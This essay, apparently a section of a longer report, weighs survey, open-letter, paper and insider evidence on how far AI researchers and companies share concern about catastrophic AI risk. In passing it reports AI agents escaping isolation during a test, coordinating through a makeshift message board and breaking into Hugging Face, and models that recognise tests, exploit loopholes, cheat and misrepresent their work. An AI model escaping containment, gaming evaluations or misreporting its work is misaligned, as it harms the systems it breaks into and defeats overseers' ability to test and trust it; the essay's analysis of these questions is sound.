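In the same round of ESPAI, 72% of respondents favoured more or much more AI safety research. But they didn't have to give anything up to say so, and researchers are probably readier than most people to support spending on research. It is also unclear what they want studied, since "safety" could mean anything from chatbots that invent facts to systems that resist being switched off.

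When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Since 51% put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, at least about a sixth of all respondents must have given such an estimate without choosing a slower pace. They may expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, or doubt that slowing down would make AI safer.

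Answers to UCL's question about pace look more cautious, though the wording explains much of that. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Researchers who are content with the present pace could disagree with that statement, as could those who want a halt. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. Few people would say they prefer an unacceptable balance, so this answer is also weak evidence of concern.

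None of these questions requires respondents to weigh caution against its drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a smaller budget for their own laboratory. The answers therefore provide little evidence for the fourth test, what people would give up to reduce the risk.

Support for slowing down may have grown since. Playtech reports that nearly 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping it.

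This is weak evidence of a shift. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and respondents to a news site's online poll are probably not a random sample. They answered about a month after Coxon's resignation, when the news was full of warnings about AI. They could qualify with papers that had not passed peer review. The question also covered only the most advanced systems, whereas ESPAI asked about AI development in general. The poll's other results resemble earlier findings, with 48.5% expecting AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity and most seeing the main dangers in how people would use it.

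### Specialists in AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, gave 272 experts two chances to move closer to agreement about which AI risks matter most. In September 2025, they rated risks and explained their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw how everyone had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

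The organisers invited 826 people who were in their database or recommended by participants, and 163 of them took part. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. To qualify as experts, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The organisers warn that volunteers may be more worried than experts in general.

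The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to environmental damage and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Each expert chose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5%. Disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous AI capabilities were each picked by about 22%. Even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if the experts had chosen at random.

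The experts' worries also didn't match their estimates of harm. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among their top concerns but twentieth in expected severity. The method may explain part of the difference, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from all 24. Still, the result resembles Marta's two answers, with a familiar problem ranking higher as a worry than as a possible disaster.

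The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This sounds far more alarming than anything in ESPAI, partly because the study set a low bar for a catastrophe. A wave of cyberattacks that killed nobody could qualify if it cost enough. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. They note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest of those is about a sixtieth of 21.5%. Both the definition and the choice of participants contribute to that gap, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

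### Does knowledge produce concern?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is based on 111 responses to 1,090 emails. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He also invited about a hundred PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts and AI safety researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study.

Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and can be switched off if it misbehaves, and they thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The clusters overlapped, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such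 risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, assuming that everyone answered both. Many people can evidently agree that researchers should be concerned without being very worried themselves, so the 77% may not reflect a consensus that the risks are a major worry.

Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The respondents least familiar with AI safety terms were also the least concerned. For instance, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those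 who knew the concept well.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, informed opinion among researchers is more worried than the surveys imply. The opposite reading is at least as natural. People who already worry about AI go and read about it, and some make it their job. Hardly anyone learns the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" by accident. (It refers to a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and 8% of the sample knew it well or fairly well.)

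The link is weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers surveyed may account for much of the link. Roughly 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them (15%) thought people can always turn AI off. If all ten safety researchers were among the 26 and none of them thought so, the share among the other 16 would be 25%.

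A vocabulary test measures contact with a particular community as well as understanding. Most of Field's respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

Field also ran an experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. Respondents were randomly assigned to read one of four short texts: three about the dangers of advanced technology, and an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and they spent just a few minutes on an extract.

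The Harvard presentation was longer and had a larger effect. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about an hour speaking about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answering objections and questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both before and after rose from 50% to 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

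So arguments can change newcomers' views, at least during the event. But people who had already read a lot arrived with estimates no higher than those who had read little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge produces concern. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in 2024. A better test would randomly assign AI researchers to a full course on AI safety that included readings from its critics, then survey them again a year later.

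## Do open letters and joint reports show agreement among scientists?

The statement that Soares's Harvard audience endorsed closely resembles one that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023. People who call concern about AI risk a consensus often cite such statements. How much agreement the signatures show depends on what signers committed to and who had the chance to sign.

### Three letters

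In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the charity that received Musk's $10 million, published a letter calling on AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. The letter raised the possibility of machines replacing humanity, but it also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, so someone worried only about present harms could sincerely sign it. Marcus signed, although he rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone.

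The institute's largest donor is the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. It collected signatures through an open web form, and pranksters added false names, including LeCun's. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them prominent AI professors such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, but that total also includes executives, writers and members of the public.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity funded largely by Open Philanthropy, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing extinction risk from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it before publication, and the centre listed AI scientists separately from "other notable figures". Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that hundreds of top AI researchers signed.

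That makes it the best of the three letters as evidence about scientists, but signing it also commits a researcher to the least. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and wants more studies can sign it as readily as someone who puts the risk at 50% and wants to close the companies down.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for something stronger, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed online. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. That range is good evidence that the worry crosses political lines, but poor evidence of agreement among AI scientists. The signatories did not specify whose agreement would count as scientific consensus.

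The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the sentence about extinction but not the pause letter or the call for a prohibition. Evidently, people can agree that the risk deserves priority and still disagree about what to give up to reduce it.

### What a signature can prove

An open letter doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it. If 500 AI researchers signed one, they would make up 2.5% of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to its survey, or 0.3% of the 165,226 authors on the UCL team's list. The rest may disagree with the letter, but they may also never have seen it, or may have disliked its wording or organisers. A letter also doesn't record the views of sceptics, who could answer 0% in a survey.

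Suppose 800 of those 20,000 researchers sign a letter about extinction and 800 others sign one calling such talk a distraction from present harms. Each organiser can truthfully announce that 800 experts agree, but the two letters provide no information about the views of the other 18,400.

Combining the letters adds little evidence of agreement, because many of the same people sign them. Bengio signed all three letters and Hinton signed two. Their names presumably also persuade others to sign, so the signatures aren't independent judgements.

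Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI systems, and their signatures alone are enough to refute the claim that no serious AI scientist fears extinction.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

People who co-author a paper endorse its argument as well as its conclusion, so their agreement is more informative than a signature on a letter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Roughly half of the 22 authors are AI scientists, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training machines by reward. The others include a philosopher, an economist, and specialists in law and policy.

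Several signatories have a stake in the subject. Four list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and a fifth, Dawn Song, is described as a vice-president at Meta in 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Others work at AI policy or safety institutes, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. The paper names no funder.

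They describe a loop in which AI systems take over research work and help build better systems, which then do more of the research. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but fades if *r* is below 1 because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the automated workforce.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They combine the underlying figures and find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the first nine would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

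The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research and that neither computing power nor data limits it. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* also extends below 1, where there would be no explosion. The authors acknowledge all this and call the evidence on computing power "mixed". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the same loop, adds that gains in efficiency alone eventually stall on the tasks AI can't do, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of AI research is automated.

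The 22 authors agree that an intelligence explosion is possible, that it could be extremely dangerous and that governments should prepare for it. They write that losing control of AI "could potentially" lead to catastrophes, with extinction "at the extreme", but they don't estimate the probability or ask for an immediate halt. Their proposals include mandatory reporting and independent auditors inside companies. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also lists "a speed limit on capabilities growth".

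News reports can easily understate this caution. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, first reports the authors as saying that self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, but later notes that they consider it far from certain.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* exists because governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit wanted a shared account of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not the United States.

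The panel gave technical feedback but did not write or approve the text. More than 30 researchers wrote it under Bengio, who chairs the project and has final responsibility. Drafts also went to senior advisers, companies and charities. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", without holding a vote or attaching minority opinions. By contrast, the member governments of the UN's climate panel approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

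Some critics of extinction warnings worked on the report. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a "normal technology", was one of the writers. Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Dietterich, who had refused to answer the ESPAI survey. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as one faction's work. But according to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio, so the involvement of 100 or more experts doesn't mean that they all endorse its conclusions.

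The report and the intelligence explosion paper aren't independent either. Eight of the paper's 22 authors also worked on the report as chair, writers, advisers or reviewers.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described broad agreement that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years, with some considering it implausible and others likely. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own chapter and report that testing has become less reliable. Models now more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The report does not show that experts expect a catastrophe.

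The writers finished before the summer's incidents. Chan and colleagues describe the best-known one, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but it makes the first edition's reassurance about existing systems look outdated.

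Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, leaving bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to other bodies, so the report cannot show how experts rank extreme AI risk against those problems.

### Scientists who doubt the machines

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*. He thinks real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that large language models are the wrong route to it. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and his co-authors argue that a language model's errors grow exponentially with the length of its output.

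If a system has a one in a thousand chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through 10,000. But this assumes that the system never notices and corrects its mistakes. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take seconds, and that they now complete some that take experts hours or days, which suggests that the systems correct many of their mistakes. They concede that the same systems sometimes cheat and misrepresent their work.

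LeCun's position is also less reassuring than it sounds, because he and his co-authors want to build machines that can learn to outperform people at "anything important that we can do". He objects to the current method and disputes that such machines would escape control, since he believes engineers can give them safe goals. Someone can doubt current methods without sharing his optimism. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the extinction statement, saying that the field has returned to an "age of research" because making models bigger is no longer enough.

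Marcus shares much of LeCun's diagnosis. He argues that language models imitate patterns in their training data, fail on problems that differ from it, and make up facts because they have no reliable model of the world. On this view, companies cannot reach superintelligence just by making the models larger. That is a reason to expect superintelligence to take longer, but an unreliable system can still do serious damage, which is partly why Marcus signed the pause letter.

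Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, disputes the idea of a self-sustaining loop of AI improvement. He accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves, but he compares this with chemists' attempts to create life. After seventy years, chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. He argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is likewise very different from a process that keeps itself going.

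He adds that AI systems pursue objectives that people supply, whereas the great advances in science came from new concepts. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" He means that no scoring rule could have led a machine from one to the other by small improvements. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

Klainerman's challenge is fair to anyone who confidently predicts superintelligence. It is less damaging to Chan and colleagues, who claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible. Making years of ordinary engineering progress in a few months could be dangerous even if AI never produced anything comparable to relativity. Klainerman's argument also rests partly on his belief that the mind is more than its physical processes, a belief many scientists reject.

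Other critics object to treating intelligence as a single quantity. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his own argument requires only that this trend continue past the human level. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, accept the prospect of an intelligence explosion but reject the idea of one enormous mind. They expect it to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with us", which leaves open whether people would stay in charge.

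### Scientists and campaigners who doubt the priorities

Little of the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* depends on AI remaining weak. They distinguish inventing a method from adopting it, which takes decades because organisations must change how they work and high-stakes uses require proof of safety. Electricity spread through factories in this way. They also argue that power comes from control over the world, that intelligence is only one source of it, and that people will increasingly work at supervising AI. They prefer to make society resilient, because drastic measures against a speculative disaster could concentrate AI in a few hands and create new dangers.

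This argument applies less well to AI companies. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other jobs because it is mostly digital, and the companies know their own work well and have a strong incentive to automate it. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the effects elsewhere. The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether faster AI research inside a few companies could become dangerous before the rest of the economy catches up.

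AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how people argue about them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that warnings about superintelligence present it as inevitable, when building it is a political choice. They argue that this limits the debate to how to make it safe, so citizens never get to decide whether they want it. They also object to multiplying a guessed probability by the value of countless future lives, because the calculation is set up so that the result outweighs any present injustice.

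They add that such calculations neglect slower ways disaster could come about. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which might then fail to deal with any threat to humanity, including AI. They also argue that companies can sound responsible at little cost, because AI either stays under control, which is "no problem for profits", or it doesn't, and profits no longer matter.

The objection to multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of future lives is effective against people who rely on tiny probabilities. It doesn't answer a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and worries about people alive today. Loi and colleagues make a stronger case about democratic control. The September paper, which has 22 authors, partly supports that case by listing the erosion of checks on power among its three main risks.

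### Did anyone change sides, and how many dissenters are there?

The clearest change in 2026 came from Paul Christiano, who was already worried about AI. Chivers reports that he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and thought it could be made safe. He went further after his September warning. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety improves. This is a striking revision by a leading specialist, but it shows concern growing within the AI safety field and is not evidence that the field's critics have changed their minds.

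LeCun, Marcus and Klainerman restated their doubts in 2026. Klainerman did so after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October, and he accepts that many of the claimed results are correct.

How many scientists agree with the dissenters depends on the claim. Those who think the risk is negligible appear to be a minority of AI researchers, since only a quarter of ESPAI's 2024 respondents put it at 1% or less. A list of signatures can't show otherwise, but the survey could be misleading if researchers who think the risk is negligible were much less likely to respond.

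Scientists who accept some risk but think it gets too much attention may be a majority. Field's survey and UCL's both suggest that the group is large, but neither included a question about whether extreme AI risk gets too much attention compared with present harms. The group's size will remain unknown until someone puts that question to a random sample of AI researchers.

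## Do the companies building AI share the concern, or gain from voicing it?

Executives and staff at the frontier developers see new AI systems before anyone else, so their warnings are unusually well informed. But many also own shares whose value depends on what people believe about AI, which makes their warnings unusually easy to suspect.

### The chief executives

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason, he writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is the Hugging Face incident, which makes him worry that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of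 dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps. Anthropic will give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check how it trains models as well as the finished product. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, and governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

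Amodei doesn't want a halt, and he expects that progress "will still seem fast". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now he believes that one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A year or two is a short delay given a risk of that size, and he argues that companies could coordinate a slowdown without losing commercial advantage or reducing the United States' lead.

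Within days, three rivals backed Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower frontier development. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, though details remained to be worked out. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

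Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of Amodei's plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main fears, which concern what happens inside the companies. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time.

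Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. His senior staff sound more worried. Meta's chief scientist signed a letter in July about the pace of development, and its chief AI officer warned about self-improving AI in November.

The firmest opponent is Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, makes the chips that most of these systems run on. In September he said the United States should develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. In the same interview he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). He had earlier called warnings of an existential threat "ridiculous" and blamed chief executives with a "God complex", according to Fortune (2026).

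Huang's estimate of zero covers only about four years, and he accepts part of the worry. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that he praised Coxon's courage and said that laboratories could slow or pause their work without waiting for the government if they felt they had lost control of it. At the same event, he took a call on stage from President Trump and assured him that the industry would not let a slowdown happen.

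The heads of four leading AI developers publicly accept that AI is dangerous enough to justify a slower pace. This agreement among competitors is striking, but it covers only the principle, and all four companies are American. None of the companies has accepted a binding limit on how fast it may improve its models.

### The employees' letter

Meta's chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. It had 1,171 signatories in July and later reached 1,386. They wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

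The signatories asked for the means to slow down, since society "may need the option to buy time". An engineer who thinks a slowdown will probably prove unnecessary could sign as a precaution. News reports made the request sound stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes the signatories as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown.

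The personal comments show how much the signatories' views vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more mildly that the statement helps establish that coordination might be needed. Only 76 people, about 6% of the July signatories, left a comment, so most signatories endorsed only the mild request.

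The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Amodei and several of his co-founders also signed. Eight of the first 20 people on the list work at Anthropic, and none works at xAI.

Signatures from senior people also make the other signatures harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who signed after Amodei did was agreeing with their chief executive, which takes less courage than signing at a company whose chief executive opposes a slowdown.

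The organisers give no total for the companies' workforces, so their figures don't show what share of the staff signed. The 1,386 signatories would be about 14% of the staff if the AI teams at these companies employed 10,000 people between them, and about 7% if they employed 20,000. These totals are only illustrations, and counting every employee of Google and Meta would make the share tiny. Even if the signatories are a minority, more than a thousand insiders is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics.

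### Staff who spoke for themselves

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was not a safety specialist. He said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate the concern inside them.

Several insiders supported him within a day or two. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from nine people, including Coxon and Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic. Alongside his estimate of more than 10%, Hubinger said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Anna Wang, who has worked at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability for literal extinction, but thought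 humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

Wang's remark is more useful than another individual estimate because it describes colleagues who did not post. But it is still one person's impression, and people tend to know colleagues who think as they do. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, also said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, but his job there was to think about how to prevent that.

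In late September, Palisade Research, an AI safety charity, published the first of its filmed interviews with current and former staff of AI companies. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said that the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

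Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The site also reports that Palisade, the charity that ran the interviews, admits its sample is not representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. It had published 12 of its 22 recorded interviews, and only one of those 12 was with someone who had worked at Anthropic.

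We can't infer from these interviews what a typical employee thinks. But some of the insiders' estimates are not extreme compared with the wider field. Nanda's lower limit of 10% equals the median answer in ESPAI's 2024 round. Irving's estimate is far above that median, and Hubinger's, which covers only ten years, is in effect far above it too.

People who believe this disagree about whether to stay at the companies. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee in the series, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both explanations are consistent with sincere concern, although Nanda's also justifies keeping his job.

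### How a warning could pay

Critics think the companies gain in two ways from frightening people. The first is marketing, since a product powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be worth a lot of money. The second is regulation. The Los Angeles Times reports the suspicion that leading companies want rules that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

Huang made a version of the second charge when he said that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). He did not name the companies. His own company, Nvidia, supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI.

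Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more to Amodei's commercial position than to his sincerity. Amodei was proposing to slow a race that his company was winning, while preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, and sees this as a reason for governments, not the companies whose incentives caused the problem, to set the rules.

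Insiders deny that their warnings are marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he and his colleagues are "actually just fucking scared". Such denials prove little, because someone using the warnings as marketing would also deny it. Mary Phuong of DeepMind handled the question better in the Palisade series by inviting viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

Insiders' statements about their employers are better evidence. Coxon called both companies irresponsible, Hubinger admitted that his company has no plan for superintelligence, and Palisade's interviewees complained that laboratories celebrate people who build models more than people who urge caution. These criticisms are unlikely to be marketing, since they tell customers that the companies cannot make their products safe. The concern also predates the products. Researchers worried about safety left OpenAI and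 founded Anthropic in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Concern about AI risk that began sincerely can still become a selling point. Anthropic suggests to investors that it is the company best placed to handle AI's dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The argument that such statements are marketing is strongest when limited to the claim that a company can profit from a view it honestly holds.

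Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies depends on its design. Suppose company A is 10 points ahead of company B on some measure of ability and each gains 10 points a year, so B is one year behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 10 points, but B now needs two years to reach A's present level, which doubles A's lead in time. If the rule restrains only systems above A's present level, B can continue at full speed and catch up within about a year.

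Amodei's phrase about limits on "unchecked" progress could describe either rule. His first step, requiring companies to host permanent evaluators, is easier to judge. It would burden a small company, but he proposes it only for frontier companies, so it would do little to keep start-ups out.

People who dismiss the danger also have financial interests. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes money when companies build more data centres, and a slowdown would probably hurt its sales. Musk's endorsement of Anthropic, a rival, also favoured a customer, because Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029. Disregarding everyone with a financial interest would exclude both Huang and Amodei, and would leave the argument to people outside the companies, such as Bengio.

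### What the companies have given up

Voicing concern takes little effort, so the companies' sacrifices are a better test of whether they mean it. OpenAI has the strongest record. It temporarily paused training of a powerful model after the summer's incidents, and in late September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety evaluations. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with a public share sale while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

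Holding back a model means giving up revenue while competitors sell theirs, which is hard to explain if the warnings are only a way to sell the product. But OpenAI's executives might have made that decision even if they didn't fear extinction. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked another company, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A model that goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product.

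Anthropic's record is more mixed. It promised to admit outside evaluators, which gives up some secrecy, without waiting for its competitors. But in February 2026 it had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge had been a clear example of a company agreeing in advance to make a sacrifice for safety, and Anthropic abandoned it before having to make one.

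Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is an imperfect measure of priorities, since safety research may need more staff time and less computing than training a new model. The figure also predates Amodei's essay. Even so, 6% is small for a company whose chief executive thinks there is at least a one in ten chance of disaster.

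Slowing AI development would now be expensive. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years. Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that some of the company's agreements require minimum payments even if demand falls. A company with such bills needs its revenue to grow fast, and in this industry that has required better models.

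Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much competition constrains them. They present the race as a coordination problem in which nobody can safely slow down alone, but he says anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models the same month their chief executives agreed on the need for pacing.

Amodei replies that if careful companies stopped building AI, they would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Someone who puts the risk at 10% to 25% can reasonably keep building AI only if he believes something like this. The belief suits Anthropic's interests, which is a reason to examine it closely, but it could still be true. If another company would build the same system a few months later with less care, a company that stopped on its own would achieve little.

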